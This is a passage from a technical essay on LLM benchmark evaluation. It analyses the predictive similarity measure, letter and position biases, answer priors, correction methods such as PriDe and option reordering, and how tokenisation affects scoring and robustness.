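| Shared word pairs | The text alone | 4.5% | 53.7% |
| MiniLM embeddings | A separate model | 54.1% | 21.1% |
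| Gradients | A separate model | 47.9% | 5.8% |
| Correlated confidence, Llama models | A pool of models | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| Correlated confidence, all models | A pool of models | 47.5% | 1.7% |
| IRT parameters | A pool of models | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Predictive similarity | The model under test | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Predictive similarity clearly comes out ahead. MiniLM, the best of the embeddings, finds far fewer paraphrases and ten times as many lookalikes.

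The exact percentages are hard to interpret because Uzunoğlu and colleagues don't define when a measure has "identified" a pair. It could mean that the paraphrase is the nearest item or that the similarity passes some cutoff. The totals also look slightly too high. Weighting the four domains by their numbers of sets gives about 75% for predictive similarity. The other measures' totals are too high by the same factor, so the comparison between measures still holds.

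They also tested whether the measures could sort questions by subject. They grouped the questions by similarity and compared the groups with the real subjects using the adjusted Rand index, which is 100 for a perfect match and about 0 for random groups. On MMLU's high-school subjects, predictive similarity computed from Qwen3 1.7B scored 55.4 and MiniLM scored 47.4. On GPQA, the scores were 63.1 and 58.4.

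Correlated confidence scored only 2.8 on the high-school subjects, though it did fairly well on the paraphrases. So it seems to have little to do with whether items come from the same subject. "Alike" can mean that two items produce similar predictions or that models tend to succeed and fail on them together, and a measure that works for one meaning may be useless for the other. Predictive similarity is good at recovering subjects, but this doesn't establish that a model that fails an item will also fail the items most similar to it.

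### Shared knowledge or shared answers

RedundantQA has a weakness that favours predictive similarity. In the published examples, the paraphrases have the same correct answer as the reference question and the same four options in the same order. The lookalikes nearly always have a different answer. This was deliberate, and the automatic check asked Gemini, "Do the following questions have the same answer?" A measure could therefore do very well by detecting shared answers without detecting shared knowledge.

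Predictive similarity can rate two items as alike because they share an answer, since the program feeds the answer into the model. Suppose two questions about Iron Man both have the answer "Robert Downey Jr.", which the tokeniser splits into four tokens. The model has to predict the first token from the question alone, but it has already received "Robert" when it predicts the second, and "Robert Downey" when it predicts the third. Its predictions for the last three tokens will therefore be much the same whatever the question was. Because predictions are averaged over all four positions, those three make up three quarters of each item's distribution, and the two items will look similar almost automatically. A similarly worded question with the answer "Chris Evans" would not share these predictions.

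Another result in the same comparison suggests that including the correct answer matters a lot. Uzunoğlu and colleagues computed embeddings from inside Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, with and without the correct answer attached to the question. Attaching it raised the share of paraphrases found from 22.7% to 52.9% and cut the share of lookalikes from 45.5% to 20.2%. It also raised the score for recovering high-school subjects from 25.1 to 51.3, close to predictive similarity's 55.4. MiniLM was tested only without the answers, so its 54.1% can't be fairly compared with predictive similarity's 77.7%.

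However, predictive similarity did much better on RedundantQA than the Phi-3 embeddings that included the answer, so access to the answer can't be its only advantage, although it may simply make better use of the answer. It also grouped questions from the same high-school subject fairly well, even though most of them have different answers. But answers in one subject tend to resemble one another. For example, history answers are often names and dates, and physics answers often have units.

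In the published economics example, the reference question asks how increased government spending affects aggregate demand, and its lookalike asks how the same increase affects government debt. The correct answer to both appears to be "Increases it", though the checks should have ruled out lookalikes with the same answer. Predictive similarity matched only 2.7% of the economics lookalikes, against 51.4% for MiniLM. If many of them share an answer with their reference question, that low rate would be good evidence that predictive similarity detects more than answers. If only this one does, the shared answer hardly matters.

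A better test would separate the fact from the answer. Consider these three questions:

- What is the capital of France? (Paris)
- Paris is the capital of which country? (France)
- Which city hosted the 2024 Summer Olympics? (Paris)

The first two items test the same fact but have different answers. A measure of shared knowledge should put them closer together than the first and third, which test different facts but have the same answer. Predictive similarity would probably pair the first with the third. It treats tokens as unrelated labels, so it would also count "CO2" and "carbon dioxide" as quite different answers.

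*kNN Prompting* uses only the distribution before the first answer token. Doing the same here would stop the answer from leaking into the later positions. It would only partly solve the problem, because a model that knows both facts will still predict "Paris" for the first and third questions.

*Structure Before Collapse* (2026) uses a method that could be adapted for this. It builds two hypothetical tables of similarities, one based on how many classes of meaning two inputs share and the other only on whether they have the same output label. It then checks how closely a model's internal similarities correlate with each table. For a benchmark, one table could mark the pairs of items that test the same fact, and the other the pairs with the same answer. The method would need many items like the three above, because the two tables would be nearly identical on RedundantQA.

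Shared answers may be a bigger problem for stronger models. A model that can answer nearly every item in a benchmark correctly puts almost all its probability on the correct answer, so its predictions contain little information beyond that answer. Like PVI, predictive similarity requires a model's probabilities, and it measures how the model responds to an answer it is given. Two items that require the same written reasoning could still have very different answers.

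### Agreement within model families

To test whether the similarity between items depends on the model, Uzunoğlu and colleagues list the similarity of every pair of items in a benchmark for each of two models, then compute the rank correlation between the lists. This works even if the models have different tokenisers, because it compares only the similarities. A correlation of 1 means that both models rank the pairs in the same order, from most to least alike.

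They report averages within each of five families:

| Benchmark | Gemma | Llama | OLMo | Phi | Qwen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| BoolQ | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| StrategyQA | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| All 18 benchmarks | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

On average, Gemma models agree with each other much less than Llama models do, though on GPQA they agree more. On StrategyQA, one Gemma model's item similarities barely predict another's. The Phi column is based on a single pair of models.

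BoolQ and StrategyQA contain only yes-or-no questions, which may explain their low figures. With only two plausible answers, the similarity of two items depends mostly on how strongly the model leans towards "yes" on each, and models can easily differ in that. This can't be the whole explanation, because PubMedQA, where the answer is yes, no or maybe, averages 0.53.

At the other end, TruthfulQA averages about 0.73, and its answers are mostly whole sentences. Related models are likely to make similar predictions in the middle of the same sentence, so some of this agreement may come from fluency in English and have little to do with the questions.

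Uzunoğlu and colleagues conclude from the high figures that the similarities are "largely task-driven rather than model idiosyncratic". This is in slight tension with their claim that benchmarks are instruments relative to a model, but both can be true, since a correlation of 0.58 is compatible with both a common structure and real differences. It is hard to tell how large the differences are without knowing how closely one model's similarities correlate with its own after a slight change to the prompt. If that correlation were only 0.6, then 0.58 between two models would be about as high as we could expect, and the apparent differences between them would be mostly noise.

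A more serious gap is that the table doesn't compare models from different families. Its "average" column averages five within-family figures. Models in one family usually share a tokeniser and much of their training data, so two of the four factors in the claim, tokenisation and exposure, hardly vary in these comparisons. The disagreement among Gemma models must come mainly from something else, such as their size or whether they were tuned to follow instructions. If the correlation between a Llama model and a Qwen model were also about 0.6, family would make little difference to which items look alike, whereas a correlation of 0.2 would strongly support the claim. Uzunoğlu and colleagues computed similarities for all five families, so they could calculate the between-family correlations without running any model again.

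Research on models' internal representations, the numbers a network computes for each input, gives a rough idea of what to expect. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that these representations become more alike across models as the models become more capable. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that a statistical correction removes much of the apparent agreement between vision and language models, but that they still agree on which inputs are near neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) finds that models also agree on which inputs are related beyond near neighbours, but agree much less on the exact distances between inputs.

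Two families of language models might likewise agree on the items most similar to a given item but disagree about the rest. A correlation over all pairs could easily miss this agreement, because most pairs of items in a benchmark are largely unrelated. It would make sense to also report how many near neighbours two models share. This argument is only an analogy, since both studies look at internal representations, not output probabilities on benchmark items.

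Even strong agreement between model families may not come from the items' meaning. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) points out that high similarity between models on ordinary text can't show whether they agree because of the text's meaning or only because the same words recur. For predictive similarity, the recurring words could be in the answers as well as the questions.

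## How a model's prior answers change item difficulty

Two models can learn equally much from a question and still choose different answers, because they favoured different answers before reading it. Under likelihood scoring, a model's preference for an answer splits into two parts:

log p(answer | question) = log p(answer) + evidence

The first part is the model's prior. The second part, the evidence, is the logarithm of the factor by which the question multiplies the answer's probability. For the correct answer, the evidence is essentially pointwise V-information (PVI), calculated with natural logarithms instead of base 2.

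Suppose two models get exactly the same evidence from a question with two options:

| | Prior | Evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, right option | −6 | 2.0 | −4.0 |
| Model A, wrong option | −5 | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| Model B, right option | −8 | 2.0 | −6.0 |
| Model B, wrong option | −5 | 0.5 | −4.5 |

Model A answers correctly and model B doesn't, even though the item is equally easy for both by PVI (about 2.9 bits). The question favours the right option by 1.5 for both models, which is enough to overcome A's prior handicap of 1 but not B's handicap of 3.

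If every model had model B's prior, the item would be hard for all of them, and a single difficulty parameter could describe it. Difficulty depends on the model only when priors differ and the evidence in the question is fairly weak. Both models would have answered correctly if the evidence had favoured the right option by 5.

The equation is true by definition, but to measure the prior, researchers must decide what to leave in the prompt after removing the question. They could keep the lettered options, some worked examples, or only the word "Answer:", and each choice measures a different preference.

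### Preferences for a letter or position

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave GPT-3 one negative and one positive film review as examples and then asked it to label the text "N/A". This text expresses no sentiment, so an unbiased model would give each label a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. Part of this prior came from the prompt, because GPT-3 favoured labels that appeared often in the examples or near the end of the prompt. Reordering four examples could change a small GPT-3 model's accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

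Multiple-choice letters have the same problem even without examples. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models and, for some of them, moved every correct answer in MMLU to the same letter. These are three of the results, in percent correct:

| | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
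| Llama 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon-Instruct 40B | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

Moving the correct answer to D makes an item much harder for Llama and much easier for Falcon. But the averages of the last four columns are 53.4, 50.5 and 67.2, within about a point of the original scores. MMLU spreads its correct answers over the letters, so a letter preference can greatly change which items a model gets right but barely change its total score. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that single-run scores stayed close to the average over the four positions on a test with a roughly balanced answer key.

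Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models were biased toward certain letters or certain positions in the list. GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias was mostly toward letters. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the four letters was 5.5 points, which hardly changed when the researchers shuffled the letters so that B might come first, but fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters. Llama 30B still had a marked position bias after the letters were removed. The researchers also found no consistent letter bias within families of models trained on the same data, so different items may be hard for even two sizes of Llama for this reason.

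Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test with newer models and written answers. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst letter on MMLU, with extended "thinking" modes switched off:

| | Immediate answer | Immediate answer, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
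| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Reasoning before the answer shrinks the gap for most models. GPT-5.2 is an exception, since its gap with worked examples of reasoning was the largest of the eight models tested. The preference can also return in another language. When models answered step by step, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was 2.9 in English but 29.5 in Arabic. Li and colleagues describe thinking models as nearly immune, but their multiple-choice evidence for this comes from two DeepSeek models.

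A gap between letters doesn't reveal how often a model changes its mind. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, ask each question several times, rotating the options so that each appears once at every letter. They then take the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all the answers, and prove that it equals

(share of questions whose chosen option changes) × (standard deviation of the letters' shares among those questions)

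A model that changes its choice on 40% of questions with a mild lean of 0.05 would get 0.02, the same as a model that changes its choice on 10% with a strong lean of 0.20.

Across 41 open models and 12 benchmarks, more accurate models changed their choices much less often (a rank correlation of −0.95). The changes were concentrated on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities. The equation at the start of the section predicts this, since a modest prior can change a model's choice only when those probabilities are close.

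Ok and colleagues also tested three recent OpenAI models on MMLU, asking for a one-letter reply. Over the four rotations of the answer options, GPT-6.1 Sol changed its choice on 3.6% of questions, GPT-5.6 Terra on 11.6% and GPT-6 Luna on 34.2%. Most of Luna's changes probably have nothing to do with option order, because two calls with the options in the same order disagreed on 16.8% of questions, and two calls with different orders disagreed on 21.0%. For Sol, the figures were 1.7% and 1.6%. Luna's main problem is that its answers vary between identical calls, and correcting for letter preference would do little about that.

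### Preferences for common wording

If a tester scores each option by the probability a model gives its full wording, options with rare words are at a disadvantage. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, use a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "Whirlpool bath", and the others are "Coffee cup", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model that interprets the question correctly will put most of its probability on "Bathtub", which is not among the options, and may give "Whirlpool bath" less probability than "Puddle".

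Their remedy is to divide each option's probability by its probability after a generic lead-in such as "the answer is:". This raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA. To check the explanation, they scored a set of cause-and-effect items by how probable each option made the same opening sentence. The scored words were then identical for every option, so none could be penalized for rare wording, and all the scoring methods did well.

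The size of the handicap varies between models, but this seems to matter little in practice. In *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing language models, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) compared this correction with three alternatives, including adjustments for answer length, on 15 models. It was the best choice for all 15 on OpenBookQA, for 10 on the harder ARC science questions and for 8 on CommonsenseQA. Using it for every model anyway lowered scores by an average of 0.6 points or less on each benchmark.

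Showing the model the options and scoring only the answer's letter avoids most of this competition. Llama 3 70B got 93.7% of the harder ARC questions right that way, compared with 69.0% when Gu and colleagues scored the answer's wording. But the eight weakest models did little better than chance with letters.

Models can favor familiar answers even when the options are listed. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) includes questions whose correct answer is "None of the above". On these questions, the models chose the correct answer 11% of the time and the most popular name on the list 34% of the time.

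### Choosing without the question

Many models do better than chance even when they see only the answer options and not the question. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) reported that models given only the options did significantly better than always picking the most common answer in 11 of 12 cases, and that larger models tended to do better. A model's prior preference among the options usually favours the right answer, so it makes items easier.

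Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how much information the options can give away. They trained Qwen3-4B to pick the correct answer from the options alone and tested it on new items:

| Benchmark | Accuracy without the question | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 83% | 50% |
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |
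| SuperGPQA | 34% | 10% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the added wrong answers, which may make them easier to recognise. These figures show that the items contain clues, but an ordinary model may not use them. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 stronger models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. All of them scored well above chance without seeing the question, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models couldn't see the question, compared with 25 of 36 when they could.

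The effect varied a lot between models on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Without reasoning, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R did almost as well with the question hidden as with it shown. Their scores may depend little on the questions. The gap widened noticeably when they could reason, so the same model's score can mean different things with and without reasoning.

### Likely and unlikely written answers

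Models also have priors over written answers, even when a task has one correct output. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode rot-13, a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places. The correct answers were ordinary news sentences, the same sentences with unlikely words swapped in, or the altered sentences with their words shuffled. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences but 13% of the shuffled ones. When asked to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was an unlikely one.

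The same sum of prior and evidence explains this. A perfect decoder would give every wrong sentence a probability of zero, so its prior would not matter. A model that is slightly unsure of some letters still has several candidate sentences, and the more ordinary ones have higher prior probabilities. For example, GPT-4 turned "Annathon writes to our Copyright Users" into "Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users".

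Reasoning reduced this effect but did not remove it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated four of the tasks with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely. Today's best models may decode nearly all of these sentences, and if so, any remaining effect might appear only in how long they reason.

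All six models in that comparison did better on likely answers. Models learn from much the same internet text, so they probably assign high probability to the same sentences. This kind of prior therefore looks more like a shared source of difficulty than letter preference does, although its strength varies.

### When failures follow the answer key

Priors can also make unrelated items look alike. A model might know the answers to 40% of a benchmark's items and pick A for all the others. If the correct answers are spread evenly over four letters, it gets every A item right and 40% of the rest, for a total of 55%. A law question and a chemistry question will both look like questions it knows if the correct answer to each is A. Two chemistry questions it can't answer will look different if the correct answer is A for one and C for the other.

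Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found this pattern in the answers of 24 models to 500 MMLU questions. After allowing for overall skill, he looked for questions that models tended to get right or wrong together. The strongest pattern grouped questions by the letter of the correct answer. To test this, he rotated the options. A question whose answer moved from B to C then behaved like the questions that had previously had C as their answer (a correlation of 0.60 to 0.64) and hardly at all as it had before the rotation (−0.06 to 0.16).

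Llama-3.2-1B was responsible for most of this. It answered "A" 81% of the time, and without it the main pattern was small enough for skill and guessing to explain, although a weaker grouping by letter remained. Only very small models seem to have such extreme preferences. In *ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogies, Gemma 3 270M chose D 89.6% of the time, while models above 4 billion parameters spread their answers almost evenly.

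Predictive similarity should have the same problem when the answers are single letters. If a model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of about 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 whenever it doesn't know the answer, all the items it doesn't know will have nearly identical distributions. The measure will group these items together whatever their subject, and HARMONY will then partly reflect where the model was guessing. This follows from the formula that Uzunoğlu and colleagues use, not from an experiment.

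### Correcting for priors

The most direct correction is to subtract the prior. In the example with models A and B, this leaves 2.0 for the right option and 0.5 for the wrong one, so both models pass. Zhao and colleagues estimate the prior from inputs like "N/A". PriDe, a method from Zheng and colleagues, estimates a model's letter preference by rotating the options on about 5% of the items, then removes that preference from the model's predictions on the rest. These methods require access to the model's probabilities.

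Another approach is to ask each question with its options in several orders and combine the results. The version that needs the least compute uses one order and its reverse, and multiplies each option's two probabilities. An option at A moves to D, so a preference that declines steadily from A to D cancels out, but a preference for the two outer letters over the two inner ones remains. With written answers, a majority vote over several orders can do the same job.

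Ok and colleagues compared these corrections on open models, using items with at least three options:

| | Accuracy gap between best and worst letter | Pairs of models whose ranking depends on the order | Change in accuracy | Change in items always answered with the same wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.7 points | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
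| Order and its reverse | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| PriDe, then both orders | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

PriDe narrows the gap between letters but does not improve the rankings. Using both orders helps with the gap and the rankings, but many of the answers it stabilises are wrong, so a steadier score does not necessarily mean the model is more capable. For Ali's purposes, it works better to count an item as correct only if the model gets it right in all four rotations. A guesser with any fixed letter preference passes an item at most one time in 256.

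None of this removes clues in the options. Chandak and colleagues therefore hide the options, let the model write its own answer, and have a second model compare it with the reference answer. On a set of competition maths problems, they measured how well this method and multiple choice each agreed with a reliable automatic marker, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Their method scored 0.97 using a second model with 1.7 billion parameters. Multiple choice scored 0.26, mostly because the model got credit for problems it could not solve without the options. On other benchmarks, some models' rankings also changed significantly under the new method.

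Free-form answers have limits. A question such as "Which of these is a mammal?" has too many right answers without the options. The model's preference for likely text also remains, since McCoy and colleagues found it in free-form answers.

A more basic objection to all these corrections is that using a prior well is part of being competent. A doctor who suspects a common disease before a rare one is reasoning correctly. Balepur and colleagues make a similar case for models that answer without seeing the question. When they read the models' reasoning, they found some shallow tricks, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more often the models recalled facts, eliminated false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When a model tried to reconstruct an ARC question, its guess matched the original in 83% of the successful cases and 9% of the failures. They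 could not rule out that the models had seen some items in training.

The objection is convincing only for some priors. A preference for the letter C contains no information about chemistry, so removing it loses nothing of value. Preferences among answers can contain real information, so subtracting them may discard it. For instance, Holtzman and colleagues' correction lowered the largest GPT-3 model's score on the easier ARC questions from 73.5% to 63.3%. Gu and colleagues refuse to correct for a preference between "yes" and "no" because they think a model should be able to produce such common words without help. A model that loses points because of this preference has a real weakness, but a different one from failing to understand the passage.

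When the clue is a fault in the item, repairing the item may be better than adjusting the score. One ARC question asks which object could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro found the answer by choosing the only object that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle and got the item wrong.

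## How tokenisation changes what an item asks of a model

A model receives an item as a sequence of tokens, and it learned separately in training what to make of each one. Two models given the same question may therefore start from quite different material. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026), in *TokSuite*, list how several tokenisers cut words and numbers. Going by their examples and rules, this is how two of them would cut the made-up label "Dihydrogen 1337", leaving the space aside:

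| Tokeniser | The word | The number |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | Di + hydrogen | 1 + 3 + 3 + 7 |
| GPT-4o | D + ih + yd + rogen | 133 + 7 |

Both produce six tokens, but only Gemma 2's tokeniser keeps "hydrogen" whole.

Most tokenisers come from an algorithm that starts with very small pieces of text and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a sample. Common words usually become one token and rare words several. The result depends on the sample and on how many merges the developers allow. Developers also add their own rules. Gemma 2's tokeniser splits every number into single digits, while GPT-4o's splits numbers into groups of up to three digits, starting from the left.

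### Dividing by the length of an answer

Tokenisation can change a model's recorded answer even when it does not affect the model's predictions. When testers score the full wording of each option, they add up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Longer answers tend to get lower totals, so some testers divide each total by the number of tokens.

Suppose two models give an option the same total log-probability of −6, and also agree on a total of −4.4 for a rival option. Their tokenisers cut the first option differently:

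| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Option (total −6) | 2 tokens, average −3.0 | 4 tokens, average −1.5 |
| Rival (total −4.4) | 2 tokens, average −2.2 | 2 tokens, average −2.2 |
| Recorded answer | Rival | Option |

The models agree exactly on how probable each answer is, but one gets the item right and the other gets it wrong.

Dividing by the number of bytes removes this problem, because an answer has the same number of bytes whatever the tokeniser. A byte is a unit of computer storage, and an unaccented English letter takes up one. If the option has 12 bytes and the rival has 10, their averages are −0.50 and −0.44, and the rival wins for both models. Two models may still choose differently because their totals differ, which reflects a real difference in their predictions.

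Dividing by characters has the same advantage. In the comparison of scoring methods by Gu and colleagues, it gave the best results for all 15 models on HellaSwag and for 13 on the easier ARC questions. They adopted it for five of their ten benchmarks. It has quirks, but they don't depend on the tokeniser. For example, it slightly helps some models on yes-or-no questions because "yes" is one letter longer than "no". Character and byte counts can also differ, as with "Abéché", a wrong answer to a *TokSuite* question about the capital of Chad, which has six characters but eight bytes.

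The same problem affects perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. It is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token, so lower is better, and a model that cuts text more finely has an advantage. Taylor and McCoy correct for this by converting every model to one reference tokeniser. If a model needs n tokens for a text and the reference tokeniser needs m, then

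converted perplexity = perplexity^(n/m)

On a collection of Wikipedia articles, Mixtral 8x7B's tokeniser produced 13.8% more tokens than Llama 3's. With each model scored on its own tokens, Mixtral had a perplexity of 4.10 and looked clearly better than Gemma 3 27B, which had 4.74. When both scores were converted to perplexity per Llama 3 token, Mixtral's rose to 4.99 and Gemma's to 4.90, which put Gemma slightly ahead.

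### The space before the answer letter

Scoring only the answer's letter avoids the question of length, but the tester still has to choose which token represents the letter. Most tokenisers treat "D" at the start of a line and "D" after a space as different tokens. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary they are numbers 35 and 423. If the prompt ends with "Answer:", a tester can add a space and look up the probability of the bare letter, or stop at the colon and look up the probability of the token that combines the space and the letter. The text looks the same either way, and published evaluations differ in which method they use.

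*Mind the Gap* (2025) compares them on 15 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. These are some of its MMLU results, without worked examples in the prompt. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between a model's confidence and its accuracy, after sorting its answers into ten bands by confidence.

| | Accuracy, bare letter | Accuracy, space and letter | Calibration error, bare letter | Calibration error, space and letter |
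|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25% | 57.95% | 7.40 | 1.74 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 60.17% | 60.28% | 1.40 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47% | 63.93% | 2.58 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.82% | 74.62% | 2.95 | 1.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93% | 83.24% | 1.10 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31% | 82.60% | 3.91 | 4.87 |

All 15 models did better with the combined token than with the bare letter, 13 of them significantly. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 2.5 points, and this unevenness changed the ranking, with Qwen 2.5 72B replacing Llama 3.1 70B Instruct in first place. The combined token also reduced calibration error for 12 models but increased it for three, including Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

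Some gains on other benchmarks were much larger. *Mind the Gap* reports that Qwen 2.5 72B gained 11.7 points on HellaSwag, and its detailed results show a gain of the same size on TruthfulQA, from 63.3% to 75.0%. A space made this much difference even though the model already answered most of the questions correctly.

The likely explanation is that the combined token is more common in training text. When "Answer: B" appears in ordinary text, the tokeniser joins the space to the letter, so a separate space followed by a bare "B" is unusual. A reasonable argument for the bare letter is that it matches the labels in the list of options.

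The OLMES standard from Gu and colleagues is meant to satisfy both arguments by also putting a space before every letter in the list. Most current tokenisers then encode the label and the answer as the same token. When *Mind the Gap* tested these extra spaces on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy with the combined token fell from 63.93% to 63.25%. So matching the tokens may not help the model much, if at all, but a fixed rule still makes scores easier to compare.

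With numbers as labels, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.21% by either method. Its tokeniser always separates a space from a digit, so the two methods are identical.

Llama 3.1 8B still showed the effect with five worked examples in the prompt, scoring 63.90% with the bare letter and 65.78% with the combined token. When it reasoned in writing before choosing a letter, the gap shrank and was no longer significant (69.64% against 70.11%), though calibration error still fell from 6.36 to 3.75. The written reasoning has probably already determined the answer, so a small change in the letters' probabilities rarely alters the choice. The strongest models of late 2026 usually write the final letter, so the tester doesn't have to choose a token.

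### Fourteen models with different tokenisers

Both of these problems arise in scoring. Comparing Qwen with Llama isn't enough to show whether tokenisation also changes how well a model understands a question, because the two models differ in training data and much else. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about one billion parameters each, with the same architecture and sources of text but a different existing tokeniser for each model. The vocabularies ranged from 259 tokens for ByT5, which reads single bytes, to more than 250,000 for several multilingual tokenisers. A token that appeared in two vocabularies began training with the same random starting values in both models.

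Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, 40% of them English and the rest split equally among Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. The test began with 40 easy questions, such as "The capital of France is", which native speakers translated into the other four languages. Another 64 covered maths and science. The researchers chose questions that more than 70% of the models answered correctly, then made nearly 5,000 test items, mostly by altering these questions in ways that change the tokens but should not change the answer. They added typos, removed or added accents, wrote Chinese in Latin letters, and put formulas into LaTeX, a typesetting notation.

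They scored the answers by log-probability per byte, so the problem with token counts doesn't arise. Their main measure is the share of its original accuracy that a model loses. A fall from 90% to 72%, for example, is a drop of 0.20. These are some of the results:

| Tokeniser | Styled Unicode letters | Science notation | Noise in English text | Average of all categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
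| XGLM | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| BLOOM | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| ByT5 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Tekken | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.27 |

The averages are weaker evidence than they look. Apart from TokenMonster, every tokeniser has an average drop between 0.22 and 0.27. When Altıntaş and colleagues trained the version with the Llama 3.2 tokeniser three times from different random starting values, its average drop was 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. Most of the differences between tokenisers are therefore about as large as those between repeated runs with one tokeniser.

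TokenMonster stands out for losing less accuracy on the altered questions. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that this is because it represents a word in much the same way with or without a capital letter or a preceding space. But it also had the lowest accuracy on the unaltered questions, averaging 76% compared with 85% for Tekken. A rough calculation from the averages puts TokenMonster at about 63% on the altered questions and Tekken at about 62%.

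Contrasts within a single category are more convincing. Unicode, the standard for encoding characters, includes decorative versions of ordinary letters, such as circled or double-struck ones. XGLM's tokeniser converts most of these back to plain letters before splitting the text, so the model receives nearly the same input as it would for the plain question. XGLM lost 0.11 of its accuracy, while the other 13 models lost between 0.51 and 0.61. The three Llama runs differed by only 0.02 here, so chance can't explain the gap. The conversion can't undo upside-down letters, and XGLM had the largest drop of all on those, 0.87, compared with 0.42 for Aya. Which kind of lettering is harder therefore depends on the tokeniser, since XGLM lost more accuracy on upside-down letters and Aya lost more on decorative ones.

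Tokenisation affects how similar two items are to a model, as well as how difficult each one is. A question in plain letters and the same question in double-struck letters can be identical inputs for XGLM but very different inputs for Llama. mBERT's tokeniser also produces the same tokens for a LaTeX formula with and without extra spaces inside its braces, while TokenMonster's does not.

Some changes that look trivial to a person caused many errors. All 14 models connected "m^3" with volume, but only eight did when it was written "$m^3$", as LaTeX requires, and only two when it was written "$m^{3}$". Six models got the number of days in a week wrong when "week" became "weak", although both are ordinary words. This failure may have more to do with meaning than with tokenisation, since the question is strange if "weak" is taken literally.

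Increasing model size reduced the average drop only slightly. With the Llama 3.2 tokeniser, the drop was 0.26 at both 300 million and one billion parameters and 0.22 at seven billion, even though accuracy on the unaltered questions rose from 78% to 93%. Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokeniser matters more than a model's size, training time or data.

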